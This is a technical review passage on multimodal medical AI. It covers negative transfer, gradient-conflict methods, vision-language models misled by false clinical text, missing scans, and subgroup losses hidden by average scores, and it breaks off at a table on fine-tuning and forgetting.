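Suppose two hospitals label chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the second uses a stricter definition. For the same faint shadow, doctors record pneumonia in 80% of cases at the first hospital and 40% at the second. A model trained on equal numbers of images from each, with no way to tell which hospital an image came from, learns to predict 60%, which is wrong for both. If 90% of the images come from the first hospital, the model predicts 76%, which is close to the first hospital's rate but almost double the second's.

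A larger network would not fix this, because the training data contain two answers to the same question. It might even learn to recognise each hospital from marks on the image and give that hospital's answer. That would improve its scores at those two hospitals, but it could fail at a third.

Separate output layers let each hospital or dataset define its labels differently, but the labels still shape the shared parameters. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, showed this by splitting a standard dataset of small clothing images into two halves and treating each half as a task with its own output layer. Training on both halves improved accuracy on the first. When they randomly shuffled the second half's labels, joint training lowered accuracy on the first half, even though its labels were still correct.

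Shuffled labels are far worse than labels on which radiologists disagree, so the experiment shows only that bad labels can do harm through shared parameters. The evidence from medicine is circumstantial. For example, the retinal datasets in *CLIMB* use mismatched grading scales. A direct test would be to repeat the training after doctors relabel one hospital's images using another hospital's definition.

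### Does removing gradient conflict help?

If conflicting gradients cause negative transfer, removing the conflict should prevent it. In 2020, Yu and colleagues proposed doing this with a method called gradient surgery, or PCGrad. Whenever two tasks' gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other before combining them (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). Yu and colleagues expected conflict to be most harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply.

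In the example with two parameters, surgery changes g_A from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) and g_B from (−1, 1) to (−0.6, 1.2). Their average is (0.45, 1.35). A step of 0.1 along this average lowers A's loss by 0.225 and B's by 0.09, compared with 0.20 and 0.05 for the average of the original gradients.

But an engineer could take the same step without gradient surgery by giving A four-ninths of the weight and B five-ninths, and raising η from 0.1 to 0.135. Any advantage of surgery has to come from recalculating the weights at every step as the gradients change. Experiments are needed to test whether that matters over a whole training run.

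Kurin and colleagues compared gradient surgery and several similar methods with simply adding up the losses. They trained models ten times with each method on a task of reading two overlapping digits, and the methods' ranges of uncertainty overlapped. On their other benchmarks, including recognising 40 attributes in celebrity photographs and controlling simulated robots, no specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. The plain sum did need standard precautions against overfitting, and Kurin and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods work largely because they also reduce overfitting.

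Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights. In their translation experiments, they trained models with French making up from 10% to 90% of the data and plotted the best trade-offs between French and Chinese. The specialised methods, including gradient surgery, all fell on the same curve. In most runs, the weights these methods calculated barely changed during training. When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had much less data, one fixed mixture beat all the specialised methods on both languages.

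Unequal tuning can distort comparisons of joint and separate training, and it may also explain why earlier papers reported gains from the specialised methods. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers trying only three widely spaced learning rates. The choice of those three rates changed the results six to seven times as much as repeating the training with a new random seed did.

These results are harder to apply to a clinical model with many tasks. Nine training runs cover the useful mixtures of two languages, but with ten tasks, trying five values for each of nine weights would take almost two million runs. Engineers would search more efficiently, but a method that found good weights automatically could still save a lot of work, even if it never beat the best fixed weights.

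Mueller and colleagues tested the underlying assumption more directly. They trained each of three image-recognition tasks alongside many different sets of other tasks, and for each set measured how closely the main task's gradient matched the combined gradient. More conflict between the two gradients was associated with worse optimisation, in that the network settled in regions where small changes to its parameters raised the loss more sharply. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. The set with the most conflict gave the best accuracy on the task of telling fish apart.

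One reason may be that some conflict between tasks is unavoidable. When joint training on two tasks has converged, their weighted gradients sum to zero, so unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions. Strong gradient conflict late in training is therefore a sign that the network has reached a compromise, which may be better or worse for a task than training on that task alone.

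Mueller and colleagues also found that the benefits and harms of joint training appeared within the first few passes through the data. At the same training loss, a jointly trained network could already perform better or worse on new images than a separately trained one. A hospital or manufacturer therefore cannot rule out negative transfer by checking for a normal training loss.

*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026), as its title suggests, holds that aligned gradients matter. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (October 2026) repeats the warning that methods for resolving conflict "can even harm performance". *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (October 2026) compares ways to choose training examples. Avoiding examples that caused conflict gave a score of 0.059, and ignoring conflict gave 0.076. Choosing high-conflict examples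 and training on them with gradient surgery did better than either. Examples that cause conflict may be the most useful for training, and if so, discarding them to protect the other tasks would be a mistake.

The main medical evidence in favour of managing conflict comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built their own method for the report-writing models. It raised a measure of clinical accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across eight such models on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays. On the strongest model, fixed weights scored 0.607 and the new method scored 0.626. Six of the seven rival methods scored between 0.604 and 0.618, and the other scored 0.076.

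That comparison has the weakness Xin and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues tuned their own method for each model but ran the competing methods at default settings and kept the fixed weights as originally published. They also tested their method without the stage that resolves conflicting directions. On one model, the score fell from 0.512 to 0.496, below the unmodified version's 0.502. On another, it fell only from 0.444 to 0.442, still above the unmodified version's 0.423, so nearly all of the gain there did not require resolving conflicts.

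None of the 2026 work overturns the finding that well-chosen fixed weights can match the specialised methods, or provides a reliable way to predict which tasks joint training will make worse. Similarity between tasks does not appear to be a reliable predictor, since in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, joint training improved the recognition of large herbivores by 3.9 points and worsened that of large carnivores by 3.4.

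In *Learning More May Not Be Better*, Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found the same unpredictability across twelve tasks that combine images and language. They trained models on one task and then another, rather than on both together. Tasks with a shared goal usually helped each other, but some tasks with similar data hurt performance. Sometimes the random seed changed the result more than the choice of earlier task did. A small drop after a single training run may therefore be chance, so a team has to repeat the training before attributing the drop to an added modality or task.

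## Can an extra input mislead a model in use?

An extra input can cause errors even after training has finished. A model might read a chest X-ray correctly when given only the image, then give the wrong answer when the hospital's software attaches an outdated note. A team can measure this by running the same model on the same patients with their notes, without them, and with false notes in their place.

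### Text that contradicts the image

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, cite two earlier studies of clinical image challenges, quizzes that ask for a diagnosis from an image and a written case. *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* found that multimodal models became more accurate as the case included more informative text. In the other study, OpenAI's GPT-4V gave a flawed rationale for more than a third of its correct answers, most often because it misunderstood the image. Doctors would also do better with more information, so the rise in accuracy alone does not show that the models relied too much on the text.

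In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital records. Half were normal and half showed one of five conditions, so guessing would score 50%. The false text paired with each X-ray came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

| Model | Image and text | Image only | Text only | Image and false text |
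|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 67% | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 68% | 83% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 50% | 78% | 20% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could get some information from an X-ray alone, but they made almost no use of it when they also had text. Once every text pointed the other way, their accuracy was almost exactly the 17% expected of a model that used only the text and had been right 83% of the time before. For MedGemma, the image was the harmful input, and adding it to the text lowered accuracy from 81% to 76%.

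The text may have revealed the correct diagnoses. The diagnostic labels in this collection come from radiologists' reports, and Restrepo and colleagues call the text a report in some places and a clinical history in others. If the models were given those reports, relying on them would have worked well until the reports were swapped.

Reports on other parts of the body also lowered accuracy. Adding five earlier reports, including ones on a knee X-ray and a brain MRI, lowered MedGemma 1.5's accuracy from 85% to 71%, but GPT-5's only from 86% to 84%. The added reports had some relevance to the current X-ray. One described an earlier chest X-ray, and all five were written to be normal when the current X-ray was abnormal and abnormal when it was normal.

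Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, compared reliable and misleading versions of the same kind of input. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 240 chest X-rays and a choice of 12 answers. For each model, they took the X-rays it had read correctly without any extra input and counted how often the addition made it wrong. These are the averages over the ten models:

| Added input | Wrong after reliable version | Wrong after misleading version | Share of the latter errors that match the false finding |
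|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow drawn on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading text usually led the models to answer with the finding it named, while misleading images and arrows spread their answers across different findings. Even an arrow pointing at the real abnormality changed 42.4% of correct answers to wrong ones.

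Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change could have turned into errors. The best model identified only 35.8% of the findings from the image alone, and the worst identified 8.3%, no better than picking one of the 12 answers at random. But luck cannot easily explain why 85.3% of the errors after a false note matched the one finding in that note. The three commercial models ran with minimal reasoning effort, and false notes might mislead them less often if they reasoned for longer.

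Ignoring all text would be a poor remedy, since average accuracy was about 24% from the image alone and 66% with a correct preliminary note. That note was based on the final report, however, so it largely supplied the answer. In a small follow-up, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image whenever it disagreed with the note, and the error rate after a false note fell from 76.7% to 41.1%. Describing the image only as the primary evidence left the rate at 75.3%, and a similar instruction made no meaningful difference in the experiments by Restrepo and colleagues. Nobody checked whether the instruction to prefer the image also made GPT-5.5 worse at using correct notes.

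### Removing or swapping the image

A good score on questions about images doesn't prove that a model used the images. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A version of MedGemma that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions from a set in which every finding was present, because it usually answered yes.

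The obvious test is to remove the image, but the result depends on what a model answers by default. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, the three multimodal models that normally used the image then either answered "no" or gave no answer. They kept their correct "no" answers and lost every correct "yes", so the measured loss depends on how many of the questions have "no" as the right answer.

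Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. The answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same diagnosis for the finding in question, and change if the diagnosis is the opposite. MedGemma 1.5 changed 24% of its correct answers after a same-diagnosis swap and 54% after an opposite-diagnosis swap, so it made some use of the disease visible in the image. Mistral-Small-4 changed 14% and 15%, so it reacted to the image but hardly at all to the disease. LLaVA-Med answered yes every time. A simple image-only classifier did best, changing 18% and 60%.

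There is less evidence outside chest radiology. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) gives one dermatology example, in which researchers masked the melanoma and MedGemma still produced an explanation that the image did not support. A single example cannot show how often this happens.

### Patients without a scan

In hospitals, a patient's record often lacks one of the model's inputs. A team may train a model only on patients with complete records and then use it on patients who never had a scan. The software has to fill the gap with a value such as zero or an average, and the model may never have learned what that value means.

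*Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026) seems to include an input that could mislead a model. The study used records of 20,000 intensive care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care within 30 days. The average blood oxygen saturation in its data is 73.4%, although the median is 95.3%, most likely because about a quarter of the patients had no reading and the software entered zero. The average is also higher for patients who later returned (86.4%) than for the rest (72.0%), probably because those who returned were less likely to lack a reading. A model trained on these data could learn that an oxygen value of zero means low risk.

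Statisticians call this informative missingness, because the absence of a value reveals something about the patient. It also occurs when doctors order a scan because they suspect a disease. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | With the disease | Scanned | Scanned and with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 200 | 60 | 160 | 48 |
| No symptoms | 800 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
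| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 240 | 52 |

Of the 240 scanned patients, 22% have the disease, compared with 6% of the others. A model without symptom data can use the existence of a scan as a substitute, even without using the image itself. If the hospital then starts scanning everyone, the average risk among scanned patients falls to 10%, but the model may still treat a scan as a sign of 22% risk.

The benefit of the scan is also easy to misjudge. Suppose it raises the share of correct diagnoses by 10 percentage points in patients with symptoms and by 1 point in the rest. Developers who test only on the 240 complete records will measure a gain of 7 points, but the gain across all 1,000 patients would be 2.8 points.

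Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, point out that a good result on complete records can lead a hospital to order more scans, which makes future patients less like the ones in the test. Their correction weights each complete record by one divided by the probability that a similar patient has complete data. In the example, doctors scan 80% of patients with symptoms and 10% of those without, so the weights are 1.25 and 10. The 160 scanned patients with symptoms then count as 200 and the 80 scanned patients without symptoms as 800, which brings the estimate back to 2.8 points. Developers have to apply the weights in both training and testing.

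Choi and colleagues demonstrated the error in a simulation where an outcome occurs only if two yes-or-no signals are both positive. With complete data, the signals were about equally useful, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84. They then hid the second signal in 80% of the cases where the first was positive and 20% of the others. In the records that remained complete, the AUC was 0.66 for the first signal and 0.93 for the second. Weighting brought the AUCs back to 0.83 and 0.85.

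The correction works only if the recorded data explain who gets a scan. If doctors act on something that never enters the record, such as how ill a patient looks, the weights will be wrong, and nobody can detect the error from the data. The correction also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being scanned. If doctors biopsy only women with abnormal mammograms, weighting cannot recover what biopsies would have found in women with normal mammograms.

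The paper's clinical example is structural heart disease, which doctors usually diagnose with an ultrasound of the heart. Of 98,397 patients with an electrocardiogram (ECG), only 12.79% had a chest X-ray. About 5% of the information that the two tests gave about the disease was unique to the X-ray before correction, and 1.8% after. The paper concludes that the X-ray adds little, which is consistent with the corrected AUCs of 0.82 for the ECG and 0.83 for both tests. But the amount of information unique to the X-ray was 0.01 in both analyses, after rounding. Its share fell mainly because the estimate of the information common to both tests rose from 0.10 to 0.48.

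Patients without scans are seldom a random sample, so these errors can also affect some groups more than others.

### How to distinguish a misleading input from negative transfer

With a misleading input, the comparison is between two runs of the same model, with parameters θ:

*P*(θ, input present) − *P*(θ, input absent)

Measuring negative transfer instead requires comparing two separately trained models, as the ICU study did when it added clinical notes. A language model summarised the notes, and another network turned each summary into 768 numbers. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, each averaged over 20 runs. A score is high when the model ranks the few patients who will return above the rest, and a random ranking would score about 0.105.

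| Model | Trained without notes | Trained with notes |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.4125 | 0.3893 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.4114 | 0.4030 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.4360 | 0.4338 |
| Transformer, notes added early | not tested | 0.4278 |
| Transformer, notes added late | not tested | 0.4357 |
| Transformer, text network fine-tuned | not tested | 0.4373 |

Simply appending the 768 numbers made XGBoost clearly worse. LightGBM's decline was smaller and less certain. Each split in a decision tree uses the column that best separates the training patients, and adding hundreds of noisy columns makes it more likely that the chosen column separates them only by luck.

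Zhang, Hadfi and Ito then fine-tuned the last four of the text network's 12 layers together with the transformer, and they say this reversed the negative transfer. The score rose from 0.4278 to 0.4373, but adding the notes at a later stage had already raised it to 0.4357. The final score is only 0.0013 above that of the LSTM without notes, and scores varied by about 0.03 between runs. The study had no transformer trained on the same data without the notes, so it can show at most that the harm went away.

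A test on a trained multimodal model suggests that the notes had little influence. Removing them changed the predicted risk by 0.0085, compared with 0.1437 for demographic and administrative data. Vital signs also added little, since a version without them had an AUC of 0.823, compared with 0.825 for the full model without notes. The study's finding that random loss of 30% of the vital-sign channels barely affected its LSTM with notes is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

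The two kinds of comparison can disagree. For length of stay in *VT-Bench*, blanking an input never helped, but a model trained on the table alone beat every combined model. The problems they reveal also need different fixes. Hospital software can filter out an outdated note without retraining the model, whereas fixing negative transfer requires changing the training. The causes can overlap, since modality competition during training may leave a model that relies too much on its text.

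Testing a model with and without an input is not enough to show that the input is safe. In the chest X-ray experiment, adding correct text raised GPT-5's accuracy from 67% to 83%. Only testing with false text showed that the model would follow the text even when the image contradicted it.

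## Which patients lose when the average improves?

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy by 1 percentage point for 95% of patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%. The average rises by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points. Among 10,000 patients, the model is right about 95 more people in the large group and 50 fewer in the small one. If accuracy in the small group started at 80%, errors in that group rise from 100 to 150. The average would still rise if the small group's loss were anything below 19 points. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the limit is 99 points, so with a one-point gain for everyone else, the average could rise even if the model failed for almost everyone in that group.

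There is strong evidence that models serve some groups worse than others. The evidence on whether adding a modality widens those gaps is mixed, and most of it comes from one Boston hospital and one collection of eye records. Average scores hid losses in several experiments, but nobody has measured how often this happens in products that hospitals use.

### Why small groups are at risk

Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so a group with 5% of the examples has about 5% of the weight. If the group's gradient conflicts with the majority's, training can keep raising the group's loss while the average falls.

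*MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this imbalance and modality competition can reinforce each other. If one group's diagnoses depend mostly on images and another's on notes, a network that learns mainly from notes will serve the second group better.

A network may also learn a cue that works only for the majority. Suppose nine hospitals use their portable X-ray machines mainly for very ill patients, and a tenth uses them for everyone. A network that treats a portable image as a sign of disease will do well on average but raise many false alarms at the tenth hospital.

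Even a model that ranks patients equally well in every group can miss more disease in one of them, because of the decision threshold. In this invented example, scores in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, and developers have chosen a threshold of 0.6 to suit the majority:

| | Majority | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the disease | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average score without the disease | 0.5 | 0.4 |
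| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at 0.6 | 84% | 50% |
| Specificity at 0.6 | 84% | 98% |

The small group's scores are all 0.1 lower than the majority's. Half of its ill patients fall below the threshold, though a threshold of 0.5 would give the group the same sensitivity and specificity as the majority.

### Gaps between groups

Models that read only images already performed worse for some patient groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that chest X-ray classifiers consistently labelled ill patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than ill patients from other groups.

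*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in CheXzero. This model learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. It diagnoses by checking whether an X-ray better matches a sentence such as "The patient has pneumonia" or its negation. The study used five public datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

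On 666 American X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The p-values for this comparison are as low as about 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is hardly possible with 666 images. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, so they greatly overstate the certainty. The gaps between groups appeared in all five datasets and in a second vision-language model.

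Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in the Spanish dataset. Underdiagnosis rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of them. The most extreme results come from small samples. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images.

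Some of these gaps may arise because Yang and colleagues set one threshold per finding for all patients. In the Boston data, the groups that CheXzero most often wrongly called healthy, including women, younger adults and Black patients, were also those it least often wrongly called ill. Shifted scores, as in the table above, would produce that pattern. Differences in illness could also contribute, since an old patient with one abnormality often has others, which makes a "no finding" result less likely.

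CheXzero's internal features also contained a lot of demographic information. A simple classifier using these features could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, whereas three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at judging race from the same X-rays. CheXzero could therefore have used race as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it did.

These results also don't show that learning from text widened the gaps. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with an image-only classifier of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data but generally larger gaps on the other four datasets. The two models also differ in architecture and training labels.

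More recent general-purpose models also have accuracy gaps between groups. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions with different combinations of race and sex. In ten instances, one racial or ethnic group had significantly lower accuracy, and in four of those the group was Black patients. An even split among four groups would give each two or three, so this is weak evidence that Black patients fared worst. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, no significant differences remained.

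### Subgroups before and after an added modality

To test whether an added modality harms a group, researchers have to compare that group's results with and without it. Zubair and colleagues published figures that allow this for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. They had 10,000 patients, each with a clinical note and a photograph-like scan of the retina. One model used only the notes. Four others combined the same kind of text encoder with different image networks. These are the AUCs on 2,000 test patients:

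| Model | All patients | Asian (158) | Black (305) | White (1,537) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.871 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.860 |
| Notes and image, EfficientNet | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.892 | 0.888 |
| Notes and image, ViT | 0.889 | 0.919 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| Notes and image, ResNet | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.878 |
| Notes and image, VGG | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.803 | 0.831 |

With three of the four image networks, the average rose while the scores for Asian and Black patients fell. Several of these falls are within the variation between training runs. The largest, 0.030 for Asian patients with ResNet, is well outside that range but is based on only 158 people.

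Adding images hurt the groups that the notes-only model had served best. This narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.077 to between 0.028 and 0.044. With VGG, the gap narrowed even though all three groups did worse. Judged by the gap alone, all of these models would seem fairer than the notes-only model.

The result also depends on which modality is added. Adding notes to images raised the AUC for all three groups with EfficientNet, ViT and ResNet, and Black patients gained the most each time. With EfficientNet, their AUC rose from 0.757 to 0.892. With VGG, adding notes raised the average slightly but lowered the AUC for Asian patients from 0.845 to 0.830.

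Zubair and colleagues avoided these losses with their own training method, which gives more weight to lagging groups and modalities. It produced a higher AUC than notes alone in all three groups.

In a larger study, *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of combining chest X-rays with the health records of intensive care patients at the Boston hospital. On 7,149 stays with both inputs, the best method had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.495 across 25 conditions, compared with 0.472 for a Transformer network that used only the records.

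The closest match to the records-only Transformer is a simple combined model that joins a Transformer for the records to an image network and trains them together. Its average was 0.489. It did better than the records-only model on 17 of the 25 conditions, including heart failure and chronic lung disease, and worse on seven. The largest losses were on diabetes with complications (from 0.601 to 0.574) and diabetes without complications (from 0.388 to 0.366). On uncomplicated diabetes, all 14 combined models scored below the records-only Transformer. The models were tested on the same patients, so the results are not independent, but the pattern makes sense because a chest X-ray reveals little about diabetes. Diabetes is also common, so the risk is not limited to rare conditions.

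Yin and colleagues then compared racial groups and found that every combined model had a larger gap in precision-recall scores between the best- and worst-served groups than the records-only Transformer did. Sensitivity varied more between groups than the false-alarm rate did, so the main problem was missed disease in some groups.

The gap between groups can widen even when every group benefits, as when one gains three points and another gains one. Precision-recall scores also depend on how common a condition is in each group, so an equal improvement in ranking can raise one group's score more than another's. Random error also tends to increase the measured difference between the best and worst of several groups, especially when some groups are small.

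*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion with data from the same hospital. Adding notes to vital signs and demographic data raised the AUC for predicting death in hospital from 0.878 to 0.894, and adding X-rays instead raised it to 0.880. Racial and age gaps existed throughout, but two measures of fairness stayed roughly the same: demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the model flags, and equalised odds, which compares sensitivity and false-alarm rates.

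The difference in design may explain much of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues converted each modality into numbers with a separate network, then trained only a logistic regression on the results, so adding X-rays could not change how their model processed vital signs. Joint training, the usual method in the comparison by Yin and colleagues, can change that. The X-rays also improved predictions in Yu's study so little that a large effect on any group would have been surprising.

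In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) added inputs to a model one at a time on two medical datasets from the same Boston hospital. The model predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted, using MIMIC-Eye, and whether patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, using MIMIC-IV-Ext-MDS-ED. Other models first turned every X-ray, heart recording and table into text. Performance rose on both datasets as they added inputs. They report that fairness between White and non-White patients improved on MIMIC-IV-Ext-MDS-ED. On MIMIC-Eye, it worsened by one measure, while by another it fell and then recovered.

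Neither trend is good evidence about the effect of adding modalities. The MIMIC-Eye sequence began with a model that used only X-rays and predicted admission for practically everyone. Its AUC was 0.513, barely above chance, but it showed no disparity between White and non-White patients, so almost any useful input would have created one.

On the second dataset, Sampath and colleagues take rising rates in both groups as a sign of greater fairness, although the gap can widen while both rates rise. Among their single-input models, the one that used only heart recordings caught 10.3% of the White patients who needed intensive care and 8.1% of the non-White patients who did, a gap of about two points. The one that used only vital signs caught far more of both groups, 69.4% and 56.5%, but the gap was almost 13 points.

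How a model weights its inputs may also matter. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) reports that weighting each modality to reflect its effect on fairness gave more even results across groups than weighting all modalities equally, though on only one dataset.

### Patients without the added input

Most patients in a hospital may lack the new input. Only 27% of the 26,947 intensive care stays in Yin and colleagues' full cohort had a suitable chest X-ray. Across that cohort, the best combined model's advantage shrank from 0.023 to 0.009 on the 25 conditions and from 0.030 to 0.007 in predicting death.

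Yin and colleagues attribute the decline to models that handle missing inputs poorly, but dilution could account for most of it. If X-rays helped only the 27% of patients who had them, gains of 0.023 and 0.030 would shrink to roughly 0.006 and 0.008 overall. These figures are approximate because precision-recall scores cannot simply be averaged across patients.

Some models handled missing X-rays poorly. In the full cohort, six of the 14 combined models did worse on the 25 conditions than the records-only Transformer, compared with three when every patient had an X-ray. Separate scores for patients without X-rays would show whether predictions got worse for them while improving for the others.

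To test the effect of missing inputs, Sampath and colleagues hid some at random after training. Performance and fairness measures both declined, even when they hid only one or two minor inputs. This is a mild test, because scans are seldom missing at random in hospitals.

### Conditions with few training images

Joint training could either hurt or help a model's performance on a condition with little data. *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging* (Kaiser, Braunmiller and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposed effects. One is negative transfer from weakly related modalities, which is hard to counteract when a condition has few images. The other is positive transfer, in which the network uses other images to learn anatomy that it couldn't learn from the condition's few images alone. Training each modality separately avoids the first effect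 but gives up the second.

Kaiser and colleagues tried to get the benefit without the harm. They first trained a generalist network on all of RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. They then fine-tuned three copies of it, each on one modality, to create specialists. In the final model, every image goes through both the generalist and the specialist for its modality, and a separate output layer for each modality uses the features from both.

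The generalist-specialist model had an overall Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.770, on a scale where 1 is perfect classification and about 0 is guessing. The best of the five models it was compared with scored slightly less. Three of those were single networks trained on all the images, and two were made only of specialists.

The differences were much larger for some individual classes. The next table uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is zero if a model finds no true case. Each change is relative to the best of the five other models on that class.

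| Class | Training images | Test images | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisfranc (midfoot) injury, MRI | 37 | 8 | +0.60 |
| Spring ligament injury, MRI | 83 | 5 | +0.56 |
| Coalition (fused foot bones), MRI | 50 | 4 | +0.56 |
| Foot or ankle haematoma, MRI | 165 | 29 | +0.55 |
| Kidney lesion, MRI | 1,627 | 234 | −0.10 |
| Normal abdomen, CT | 57,432 | 6,689 | −0.11 |

According to the paper, the new model detected six classes, each with fewer than 100 images, on which every other model scored zero. The evidence is weak because, with four test images, each image changes sensitivity by 25 percentage points, and the gain for coalition varied by 0.36 between training runs. The paper also lists coalition and spring ligament injury among the six classes, but elsewhere it reports that one of the single networks scored 0.400 and 0.316 on them. The gains over those scores would be much smaller.

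The losses at the bottom of the table are based on far more test images. A model designed to help rare classes did worse than the best alternative on normal CT scans, which are among the most common images in the collection. The comparison is demanding because no single alternative was best on every class. "Rare" here refers to the number of training images, so a condition can be rare in a dataset but common in hospitals.

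The specialist-only model provides clearer evidence that pooled training can help. Compared with a single network trained on all the data, it did better on lung CT and ultrasound but worse on all eight MRI body regions. Its MRI specialist started from a network trained on all three modalities, then apparently lost some useful features when it trained on MRI alone. This loss, a form of catastrophic forgetting, affected classes with few images most.

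Adding the generalist back recovered many of those classes. A single network with 35 million parameters did not, so size alone does not seem to explain the recovery. But Kaiser and colleagues did not test a pair of networks trained only on MRI, so it is unclear whether the CT and ultrasound images mattered or whether any second network would have helped.

The study's evidence of negative transfer is less direct. Average F1 on the MRI classes with few images rose from 0.409 to 0.454 when each modality had its own output layer instead of sharing one layer for all 165 classes. Interference from the other modalities would explain this, but the study did not measure the gradients.

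The largest gains in *CLIMB* also tended to be on small datasets, which supports pooling. Wasi (2026) argues the opposite in *Biomedical NLP Demands Specialization, Not Generalization*, warning that generalist models neglect rare diseases and under-represented groups. The paper offers a mathematical argument instead of measurements. It compares the total risk of a generalist that performs *T* tasks with the risk of a specialist that performs one, and finds the generalist riskier by a factor that includes *T*. But a hospital with *T* tasks would need *T* specialists, so the factor *T* cancels. The argument then depends on the assumption that specialists are more accurate at each task, which is the point in dispute.

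### What average scores hide

The specialist-only model is a real example of an average hiding a failure. Its overall score was 0.764, compared with 0.752 for one of the single networks trained on everything, so anyone choosing between them by overall score would have picked it. But on MRI images of pituitary disease, it missed every case and had an F1 of zero, while the single network had an F1 of 0.727.

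Averaging over conditions instead of patients gives rare diseases more weight, but an average over many conditions can still hide a failure in one. With 165 classes, a fall from 0.727 to zero in one class lowers the average by only 0.004.

The remedy is to publish results for each condition and group. Several of these studies did so, but their datasets often limited what they could report. Three of the five chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used have no record of race. In their chest X-ray experiment, Zubair and colleagues used a version of the data without race labels, so they could compare only men and women. Without those labels, a team cannot detect a loss among Black patients even if it looks for one.

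## How does an update in one domain change behaviour in another?

Developers usually change a model after releasing it, by adding modalities, fine-tuning it for new tasks, rewriting its prompts or switching to a newer base model. Any of these updates can also change a function the developers did not intend to alter. In published experiments, the damage ranged from none to the complete loss of an earlier ability, and standard tests sometimes missed it.

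### Overwritten parameters

Fine-tuning a model on chest X-rays alone gives every other task a weight of zero, so nothing in the loss penalises damage to those tasks. Prangon, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities*, measured how bad this can get. They trained a small network to classify kidney CT slices and brain MRI scans, then added chest X-rays, which it had never seen. Each modality had four classes, such as cyst, stone, tumour and normal for the kidney. These are the accuracies, averaged over three training runs for chest X-rays:

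| | Chest X-ray | Kidney CT | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | not trained | 99.05% | 90.93% |
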